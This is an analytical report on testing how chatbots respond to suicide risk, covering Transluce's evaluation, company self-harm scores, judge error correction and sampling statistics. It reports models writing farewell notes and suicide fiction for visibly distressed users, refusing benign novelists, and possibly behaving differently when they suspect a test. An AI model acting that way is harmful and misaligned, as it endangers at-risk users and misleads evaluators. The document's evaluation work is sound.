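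Counting referrals does catch a fault that a test of facilitation alone would miss. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

If a judge gives one score for the whole reply, a helpline number can offset a farewell note in the same reply. The measured facilitation rate is then too low, especially for chatbots that include helpline numbers most often. VERA-MH avoids this problem by scoring separate dimensions.

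A tester can check any judge by deleting helpline numbers and expressions of concern from a sample of replies and running the judge on them again. The overall rating may reasonably get worse, but the facilitation label should stay the same.

### Judges that mistake a sad story for harm

Neither SIM-VAIL nor VERA-MH reports how well its judge handles fiction, and their results for ordinary conversation give little indication of which way the judges would err. In VERA-MH, the most common disagreement between the main judge and a clinician was that the judge rated as high potential for harm what the clinician rated as best practice. Across all ratings, however, the judge underestimated serious harm about as often as it overestimated it. Nguyen and colleagues found that a classifier and a judge gave very different results for attacks with a fictional frame, which is another reason not to assume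 that a judge interprets stories correctly.

False alarms would be especially damaging here because most stories about suicide only depict it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 stories facilitate self-harm. A judge that catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will report 16 + 49 = 65 cases, or 6.5 per cent instead of the true 2 per cent. Three-quarters of the reported cases will be harmless, so a developer who trained a model against that judge would mostly teach the model to avoid sad subjects.

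A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total statistically, but those rates have to be measured on fiction. One way is to write pairs of equally bleak stories that differ in a single respect. For example, one version includes the text of a farewell note that the user could send, while the other only mentions that there was a note. If the judge flags both, it is probably reacting to the mood. Clinicians should label the pairs using the whole conversation, including any signs of distress from the user, and it would help if some raters knew fiction well.

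### Models that suspect a test

A chatbot may behave differently if it detects that a user is simulated. It may become more careful, so that the test understates facilitation. In fiction, it may instead treat a request as harmless because no real person is in danger, and write a farewell note it would otherwise withhold. The test would then overstate what a real user could obtain.

Nour and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being tested. This is mildly reassuring about those nine chatbots, but a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them, and newer models may be better at detecting them. The repetition that VERA-MH's clinicians complained about may be one such sign.

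Testers can read the model's reasoning, where it is available, and compare facilitation rates in conversations with and without signs of suspicion. They can also run the same conversations with an added statement that the user is simulated. If the facilitation rate barely changes, suspicion probably has little effect on that model. If it changes a lot, the tester should repeat the test with messages from real, donated conversations before relying on the score.

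## What tests find about suicide-related fiction, role-play and farewell notes

Most tests of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, including SIM-VAIL, include no requests for a story. Transluce's evaluation, published on 31 August 2026, covers both fiction and farewell notes and is the main evidence on what models will write for users who appear to be at risk. AI companies also publish self-harm scores for their own models, but these provide much less information about fiction.

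### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The companies released these models between May 2024 and July 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, or newer models.

If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each user. The average conversation had about 20 messages, ten from each side, which is as long as a SIM-VAIL conversation but much shorter than the months Sophie Rottenberg spent confiding in ChatGPT.

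The simulated users were experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases, so a rate from this test does not estimate prevalence. The number of different situations matters more than the number of conversations. If only ten of the 157 users asked for a story, a model's record on fiction would be based on ten situations, however often Transluce repeated them.

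Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate these behaviours. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use.

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. The patterns address the complaint that simulated users don't write like real ones, and few outside testers have had comparable data. However, they describe users of ChatGPT and Claude, who may write differently from users of DeepSeek or Gemini. Both companies were also being tested, and the patterns they supplied shaped the test, so they could in principle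 have influenced how hard it was.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their consumer apps with their APIs, which most outside evaluators test. Transluce has been fairly open about this arrangement. It has published a template of the legal agreements it signed with all three companies, and a disclosure that explains how the conditions of the work might affect its independence. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

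An interactive report gives the rate of each behaviour across models. The public dataset behind it, SimMH-Chat, contains the transcripts, more than a million judging results, the users' profiles and the judges' criteria. Researchers who disagree with Transluce's definitions can relabel the transcripts without running the conversations again, for example to separate stories that only depict a death from stories that include a letter the user could send. Another dataset, MHUsage, describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form designed to protect their privacy. Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce also planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

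### What newer models still write

In these tests, newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support significantly more often than older models did. Transluce found a large drop in a related problem, the reinforcement of delusions and mania. The newest models did this in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the newest models vary so widely, a user's risk still depends heavily on which one they use.

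Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because their developers no longer offer them in consumer apps. People who used GPT-4o inside ChatGPT may have received different replies, since the app had its own instructions and safeguards. Moore and colleagues had the same problem when they reran GPT-4o on old conversations. It is therefore unclear how much newer models have improved, though there is little doubt that they have.

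Many of the remaining problems occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still write creative pieces about suicide even when details suggest that the piece may be about the user's own death. Transluce also found a few remaining cases where models gave practical help with preparing for death, usually by assisting with tasks such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

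Safety training may explain why models find tasks harder than conversation. A direct statement of suicidal intent probably resembles the examples used in that training, whereas a request to draft, edit or continue a text resembles ordinary work, which developers train models to do well and in the tone the user wants. Transluce did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with *DelusionEval*, in which the Qwen model often excused harmful replies as creative writing.

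Transluce found that newer models almost never "facilitated" suicide, but it uses the word more narrowly than the definition given earlier, which also covers preparation. It deals with creative writing separately and describes help with farewell notes as support for death preparation. A model that almost never facilitates suicide in Transluce's sense could therefore do so noticeably more often in the broader sense, depending on how many notes it wrote and how many of its stories contained something the user could use.

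According to Axios, most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce describes the remaining cases of help with death preparation as few. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Axios is counting models and Transluce is counting conversations. If 20 models each had 200 conversations with suicidal users and helped with a farewell note in two of them, all 20 would have helped, but in only 1 per cent of conversations. Transluce writes that recent models "remain willing" to produce suicide-related fiction, and doesn't describe this as rare.

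Axios lists three kinds of harmful material that models supplied while telling the user to seek support: suicide-related creative writing, practical help with preparing for death, and narratives that encourage delusional thinking. Transluce's judges scored each behaviour separately, so they could record that a response included a farewell note even if it also gave a helpline number.

Transluce reports that newer models still sometimes handle role-play and creative writing about suicide badly. There is little other evidence on role-play about suicide. Telos's May 2026 role-play test used a single scenario, so its result cannot be generalised to other characters or users.

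### From a reply to a harm

Transluce measured 14 behaviours in models. Clinicians understand well how half of them affect people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. These include willingness to write suicide-related fiction, which Transluce calls a grey area. Transluce measured what models do, and it would take several further steps to infer whether the fiction harms anyone.

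| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A model wrote the story or note in a simulated conversation | The transcripts, as labelled by automated judges |
| It would do the same for a real person in that state | The realism of the simulated users, and real cases such as Rottenberg's |
| The text would make preparation for suicide easier | Strong for a finished farewell note; for a story, it depends on the contents |
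| The person would become more likely to attempt suicide | No direct evidence |

A suicidal user can use a farewell note as soon as the model writes it, so a developer can reasonably stop models from writing such notes without waiting for evidence about their effect on suicide attempts. The effect of a story is much less certain, and a general ban on bleak stories would affect many more people, most of them not at risk, so it would need stronger evidence.

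The companies' responses to the study did not address this distinction. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, said that Gemini "continues to improve". Anthropic welcomed such reports for showing where its safeguards work and where they could improve, and cited its training and the classifiers it uses to detect signs of crisis.

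None of the company statements that Axios quotes mentions fiction or farewell notes. This omission is weak evidence of what the companies think, because the statements were short comments to a reporter and both OpenAI and Google were facing lawsuits over users' deaths. Florida had also sued OpenAI.

### Banners and system prompts

Transluce also found that models generally do not behave more safely in a consumer app than through the API, apart from the app's banners offering crisis resources.

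Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot app, has one such banner. Anthropic says a small classifier scans active conversations for moments when a user might need more support, and flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. The app then shows the banner, through which the user can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find resources for their country. The resources come from ThroughLine, an online crisis support provider with a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

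Flagging fiction by its subject is crude, but it is good enough for deciding when to show a helpline banner. A novelist who doesn't need the banner can ignore it and go on writing, so a false alarm is far less disruptive than a refusal. However, the banner does not change the reply, so a farewell note written for a user at risk still counts as facilitation.

In its system cards, Anthropic attributes some safety improvements to the Claude.ai system prompt. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The difference came from safety instructions in the app's system prompt. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse responses than earlier models in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Updates to the Claude.ai system prompt largely fixed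 the problem.

These results don't necessarily contradict Transluce's. Anthropic measured how its own models handled harmful requests under particular instructions, while Transluce compared apps and APIs across a wider set of behaviours. "Not generally safer" also leaves room for exceptions. But Anthropic's results raise concern about other companies' products built on the same models, because a companion app that uses Claude through the API does not automatically include the Claude.ai instructions. Its users could encounter the worse responses that Anthropic had corrected in its own app.

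### Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn scores

Anthropic's most detailed public account of its self-harm tests covers the Claude 4.5 models, which newer models have since replaced. The account is still useful because Anthropic tested the same models in three ways. It ran all three tests without the system prompt to see each model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

The single-turn test uses three kinds of invented messages. Some involve clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking for details of methods. Others are benign, such as a question about suicide prevention research. The rest are ambiguous, and Anthropic includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress among them.

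The multi-turn test checks whether, over a longer conversation, Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. For the last test, Anthropic used real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and which they had shared through the app's feedback button. It then had a newer model continue each conversation from the middle. This technique, called prefilling, is demanding because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

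| Share of appropriate responses | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing an old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models scored nearly the same on single messages but differed widely in conversations. The gap between the best and worst was 1.5 percentage points for single messages, 30 points for multi-turn conversations and 55 points for continued ones. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4 per cent of single messages involving clear risk and 14 per cent of multi-turn scenarios.

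Conversation length might explain that drop, but so might the multi-turn test's broader standard, which Claude can fail by being overbearing as well as by being unsafe. The 14 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, because writing a farewell note and giving too many helpline numbers would both count as inappropriate, although only the note is facilitation.

Opus 4.5 also did better when continuing old conversations (the prefilled test) than in the ordinary multi-turn test, even though Anthropic considers the prefilled test harder. This may be because users in the prefilled conversations had already expressed their struggles, whereas the multi-turn scenarios varied in severity and urgency. If so, the 91 per cent score is encouraging for users who express distress openly, but is little evidence of how the model responds to users who express it through a character.

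Anthropic also used prefilling to test for sycophancy, on a broad set of old conversations that it had not filtered for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10 per cent of these and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so the figures aren't comparable with those for self-harm. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off with warmth, and notes that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive to users. The same trade-off could affect fiction, because a model that is warm and pleasant to write with may be slow to interrupt a story that has begun to resemble the user's life.

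For single messages, Anthropic gives scores for requests that show clear risk and for benign requests, and Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 per cent of the benign ones. Anthropic gives no score for the ambiguous group, which includes fiction, so the nearly perfect results on the easy cases don't show how Claude handles a request for a story from someone who might be at risk.

Later system cards show less steady improvement, including a decline with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the gains of the 4.5 models. Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, but Anthropic judged its replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky behaviour less dangerous. Extra detail can turn a supportive reply into one that facilitates the behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn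 tests. The contents of another Anthropic system card list sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but no heading for fiction.

### OpenAI's "not_unsafe" scores

In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI used a metric called "not_unsafe", which it defines as a check that the model did not produce anything disallowed under the relevant policy. Language models grade the replies, and a score of 0.9 means that one reply in ten broke the policy.

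A useless reply can pass this check, and a bare refusal normally would. A story's score depends on how the grader applies the policy. OpenAI's public rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm doesn't mention fiction, so an outsider can't tell from a not_unsafe score how the grader would treat a bleak story written for a user who seemed at risk. Judging by the names of the two self-harm categories, "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions", a farewell note would not count as instructions, and a story might fall outside both.

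OpenAI has twice scored the same two versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. One dates from 15 August 2025 and the other from 3 October, when OpenAI launched an update for sensitive conversations. The first scores appeared in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, and the second in the GPT-5.1 system card.

| Category and source of the score | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
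| Self-harm intent, addendum | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 card | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Mental health, addendum | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 card | 0.251 | 0.944 |

According to the addendum, the update nearly halved failures on self-harm intent, from 12.6 to 6.7 per cent, but in the GPT-5.1 card the two versions have identical scores on that category. OpenAI had warned that its evaluations might change, so the test conversations or the grader may have been different. Even so, the improvement is weak evidence of progress because it disappeared when OpenAI scored the same versions again. The improvement on mental health, which OpenAI scores separately from self-harm, appears in both documents and is far too large for such changes to explain easily. The GPT-5.1 card also shows a rise on self-harm instructions, from 0.858 to 0.943.

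OpenAI distinguishes offline evaluations, which use prepared conversations, from online measurements of live use. The offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and OpenAI seeds them with undesirable replies from past models. An offline mental health score of about 0.25 therefore does not mean that three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies to distressed people were unsafe. Online measurements can indicate how common a problem is among real users and whether it changes as people use the product differently. OpenAI reported early online results with GPT-5.1 for mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm and suicide.

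A rate measured online can fall because fewer people in crisis used ChatGPT that week, even if the model is unchanged. It also depends on detecting the relevant conversations, and a user who expresses despair only through a character would be easy to miss. Prepared tests avoid both problems because the tester chooses the conversations, but for the same reason they cannot measure prevalence.

OpenAI builds its hardest tests around cases that its existing models were not handling well. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it favours the next model in any comparison, just as selection favoured GPT-4o when Moore and colleagues reran it. Some of the progress that OpenAI reports on these tests may therefore come from how it selected the cases.

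In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a safe completion rate, which is nearly the same measure as not_unsafe but covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole. It also ran these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Unlike a banner, this information could in principle lead the model to decline to write a farewell note. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these tests.

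This design suits the problem of fiction better than not_unsafe scores for explicit requests do, because a user may mention despair early on and ask for a story much later. OpenAI says its related training for ChatGPT aims to teach the model to connect such signals without overreacting in ordinary conversations. But it describes the Astra tests by subject, not by type of request, so the gains could come mainly from factual questions that follow a warning sign, with little change in how the model handles stories.

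The card reports separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, which include self-harm but not fiction. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, though the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

OpenAI has since widened its mental health testing. It introduced MentalHealthBench in September 2026, partly because most existing tests concentrate on emergencies. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on that benchmark and on tests with adversarial simulated users, but neither heading mentions fiction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses three tracked categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its thresholds for these capabilities do not apply to self-harm.

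### Recognising distress without referring the user

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a test called DistressBench in October 2026. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35 per cent of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a user's distress but did not refer them to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models offered empathetic language instead.

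Scale AI found failures in 35 per cent of conversations, but the article's headline presents this as 35 per cent of chatbots. Every model could have failed about a third of the time, for example. Nix had described a similar result four days earlier, probably from the same research, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent evidence.

DistressBench's result is compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models connect users with human support more often, because the rate can rise a good deal and still leave many users without a referral. An app may also show a banner with the resource that the model's reply leaves out. A missing referral is not always a mistake, since some users have already called a helpline or said why they won't.

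In the fiction tests, the models had detected the distress. Schwettmann explained the help that models gave with stories and notes differently: "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". Some of the failures probably do begin with a missed cue. But a reply that urges the user to seek support and then supplies the farewell note suggests that the model detected at least some risk and helped anyway.

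A model that misses a user's distress needs training on indirect signs, such as a character who shares the user's circumstances, while a model that notices the distress and still writes a farewell note needs training on what to do next. Testers could distinguish the two faults by recording, for each harmful reply, whether the model had acknowledged the user's distress by that point in the conversation. An expression of concern would be good evidence that the model had noticed, though the lack of one would not prove that it hadn't.

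## Estimating facilitation rates from test results

A facilitation rate is the share of conversations in which a chatbot facilitated self-harm, out of those in which the user asked for something that could facilitate it. Testers can also calculate it per reply or per user, which gives very different numbers from the same transcripts.

### Replies, conversations and users

Suppose 100 simulated users each have five conversations with a chatbot, which replies ten times in each. Of the 5,000 replies, 20 facilitate self-harm. Each of these 20 replies is in a different conversation, and ten of the users held those conversations. The facilitation rate is 0.4 per cent of replies, 4 per cent of conversations or 10 per cent of users.

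The conversation is usually the best unit for measuring how often a model writes farewell notes, because a user needs only one note. The rate per user is the share of users who would get a note if they kept coming back, so it rises with the number of conversations each user has.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had several branches in which the teenager behaved differently. The study counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch, which gave a failure rate of 43.3 per cent. In single branches, the rate was 19.9 per cent when the teenager accepted an offer of outside help and 23.7 per cent when they declined. These figures cover different sets of conversations, but the "any branch" rule probably explains much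 of the gap between the first rate and the other two.

For each conversation, the tester should record five separate entries. The table shows these entries for three possible responses to a user at risk who asks for a farewell note.

| Entry | Concern, a helpline number and the note | Bare refusal | Question about suicide, and help with a different letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | No | No | No |
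| Facilitation | Yes | No | No |
| Recognition of distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support offered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal of the note | No | Yes | Yes |

SAFE-Teen also shows why recognition needs its own entry. Mock and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning that nine chatbots produced before replying. Replies failed 66 per cent of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58 per cent when it identified the risk but the plan didn't cover everything the criterion required, and 14 per cent when the plan covered everything. The risks that chatbots noticed may have been the easier ones to handle, so planning may explain less of the difference than these figures suggest.

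### A matched design

To find out why a model complies, a tester can send the same request in several versions that differ only in the features of interest. For farewell notes, two features matter most: the fictional frame and the distress cue. In the direct version, the user asks for a note of their own, and in the fictional version they ask for the same note as part of a story. The cue is an earlier message in which the user says they see no future. (Asking directly for a farewell note is a warning sign in itself, so the direct version without a cue lacks only that earlier message.)

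Suppose a model writes the note at these rates:

| | No distress cue | Distress cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional frame | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Direct request | 8% | 3% | −5 points |
| Effect of the frame | +82 points | +57 points | |

The fictional frame raises compliance by 82 percentage points without a distress cue and by 57 with one, an average of 69.5. The cue lowers compliance from 90 to 60 per cent in fiction and from 8 to 3 per cent in direct requests, an average drop of 17.5 points. Although the drop in points is six times as large in fiction, the cue removes only a third of the compliance there, compared with more than 60 per cent of it in direct requests. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the model is more responsive to distress in fiction. Testers should publish all four rates, not just the effects, so that readers can make this comparison.

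If the tester runs equal numbers of each version, the model complies with 40.25 per cent of requests overall, so its refusal rate is 59.75 per cent. A second model that complied with 40.25 per cent of requests in every version would have the same refusal rate, even though neither the frame nor the cue affected it. It would refuse most novelists and write notes for two-fifths of the people who asked directly after describing despair. But it would be safer than the first model for at-risk users who asked for fiction, because it would comply with about 40 per cent of their requests instead of 60 per cent.

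Researchers already use this kind of design. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) ran the same simulated users with and without delusional beliefs at matched levels of distress, to separate the effects of the delusion and the distress. Mock and colleagues copied each conversation at a chosen point and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. When the teenager declined outside help, the rate at which models fostered emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points.

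The copying method yields few comparisons for a chatbot that rarely offers help, because the researchers could compare accepting help with declining it only where the chatbot had offered it. In the farewell-note test, the tester can avoid this problem by placing the cue in the user's opening messages, before the chatbot has done anything.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

An automated judge's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves alone. If θ is the true facilitation rate, the share of conversations the judge flags, *p*, is

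*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 per cent. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would catch about 21 of the 23 true cases and wrongly flag 29 of the other 977, so more than half of its 50 flags would be false alarms.

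*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the dividing line is a true rate of about 23 per cent. Current models' facilitation rates are probably well below that, so uncorrected results will tend to make the models look worse than they are.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity. At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms would account for all the flags and the corrected rate would be zero, while at 0.99 it would be 4.5 per cent. Testers have to estimate specificity from conversations that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. With 1,000 test conversations and a labelled set of 100 true cases and 200 harmless ones, the interval would run from zero to 5.2 per cent.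 With 2,000 harmless ones, it would run from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. When facilitation is rare, testers should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on harmless conversations, especially sad stories that facilitate nothing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula with a judge similar to the invented one, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers estimated the specificity from only 94 labelled pairs of review comments, three of which the judge got wrong, and applied that estimate to 65,704 pairs. Their intervals included the uncertainty from the small sample, which chatbot testers often leave out.

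#### When one correction does not fit all

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the labelled sample and in the test. In a matched design this is doubtful, because fiction can change how a judge classifies a reply. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies as stories without changing their meaning. Human labels stayed the same, but one judge missed 36 per cent of the harmful replies instead of 12 per cent, and another missed 70 per cent instead of 50. The miss rate of a third, LLaMA Guard, hardly changed. These were small specialised judges, and newer results are more reassuring. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed text before or after 600 replies and found that this barely affected most of the eight judges they tested, though a few had specific weaknesses. But adding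 a sentence changes a reply much less than turning it into a story.

Suppose a model's true facilitation rate is 10 per cent for both fiction and direct requests. The judge's specificity is 0.97 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for direct requests and 0.66 for fiction. It will flag 11.7 per cent of the direct conversations and 9.3 per cent of the fictional ones. If the tester corrects both rates using the sensitivity and specificity for direct requests, the direct rate comes out at 10 per cent and the fictional rate at 7.2 per cent. Fiction then looks safer only because the judge misses more of the facilitation in it.

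The same fault can affect comparisons between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example from biology questions. Applying the same correction to two models led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong one, because the judge graded one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model before using a shared correction. In a test of fiction, the tester would also need to check accuracy for each combination of frame and cue.

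The main alternative is prediction-powered inference. The tester starts with the rate that people found in a random sample of the test conversations, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, this method worked better when the judge's accuracy differed between models. Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the test. With Rogan–Gladen, the tester can deliberately collect extra examples of facilitation, which is useful when a random sample would contain only a few.

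Neither method can fix a disagreement over what counts as facilitation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly applied their default standard of what is unsafe, even when instructed to use another. A judge told to count farewell notes may still count only information about methods. This would show up as low sensitivity in the labelled sample, provided the sample contained enough notes.

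The human labels may be disputed too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and interviews showed that they were applying different clinical frameworks. A rate corrected with such labels estimates only what these raters would have said. Clinicians should find it easier to agree on a narrow question, such as whether the user could send the letter as written, than on whether a reply was safe.

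### When a test finds no failures

If a chatbot never facilitates self-harm in *n* independent conversations, its true rate could still be above zero. A chatbot with a true rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through all of them without a failure. Setting that probability at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / *n*

When a test of *n* conversations finds no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true failure rate at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new operation. It works well when *n* is above 30. With no failures in 300 conversations, the limit is 1 per cent. If the judge catches only 90 per cent of failures, the limit rises to about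 1.1 per cent.

A clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, is quite strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts. If a model's harm rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is either 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that testers should work out what a test could establish before running it.

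All of this assumes independent conversations, and repeated runs of the same simulated user aren't independent. If a chatbot recognises one user's distress in the first run, it will probably do so in the next nineteen, because the profile, the hints and the request are all the same. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard adjustment from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

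Here *m* is the number of runs per user, and ρ measures how alike the results for one user are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different users) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations they are worth. With ρ at 0.5, a budget of 1,000 conversations without a failure would give these limits:

| Simulated users | Runs each | Worth, in independent conversations | Upper limit |
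|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If 50 users with 20 runs each produce no failures, a tester who treats the runs as 1,000 independent conversations would get an upper limit of 0.3 per cent from the rule of three, about a tenth of the proper figure. The tester can't estimate ρ from these results, because every conversation had the same outcome. A cautious tester would count users instead of conversations, which gives a limit of 3/50, or 6 per cent.

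The problem also affects tests that do find failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test three times larger. Miller also shows that extra runs soon stop helping because they average out the chance variation in a model's replies but not the differences between questions. In one worked example, even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of the variance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that with few users, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow even after allowing for related questions.

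Some repetition is still worthwhile. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one reply from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and that three replies were enough for 95 per cent. Many runs help a tester find out whether a particular persistent user could eventually get a note. When the goal is to estimate a rate across users, the money is better spent on testing many more users with a few runs each.

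### From a test rate to prevalence

To estimate prevalence from a test, one would multiply the facilitation rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real use and add the results.

As an example, the two models from the matched design might each receive 1,000 real requests for farewell notes, of which 940 are for fiction without a cue, 30 are for fiction with a cue, 20 are direct requests without a cue and 10 are direct requests with one. A note counts as harmful compliance in every case except fiction without a cue.

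| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate in the test | 59.75% | 59.75% |
| Refusal rate in real use | 13% | 59.75% |
| Harmful compliance in the test | 18% | 30% |
| Harmful compliance in real use | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Novelists refused, of 940 | 94 | 562 |

The first model's rate of harmful compliance is 18 per cent in the test but 2 per cent in real use, because three-quarters of the test conversations were dangerous and only 6 per cent of the real ones are. The two models also have nearly the same rate in real use, mostly because fiction with a cue, the only category where the second model does better, makes up half of the dangerous requests. These shares are invented, and only the companies have the records to measure the real ones.

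A claim about prevalence should specify whose conversations it covers, which of them count, what the chatbot did and over what period. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) asks in how many conversations per year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when American users seek support about suicide or self-harm. In a collection of reported incidents, the researchers found two suicides for 2024 and, for 2025, six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general accounts, one of them OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Such reports show that the harm occurs, but they can't supply a rate because nobody reports the conversations that went well.

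### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with real use of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by New York-based Slingshot AI. A separate safety classifier reads what users write and shows a crisis banner when it detects a risk of suicide or self-injury.

On the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, which cover self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2 per cent of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18 to 52 per cent for six general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. On the self-harm prompts alone, Ash's rate rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent after the researchers added a line of context. On two other test sets, every model scored close to 100 per cent, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

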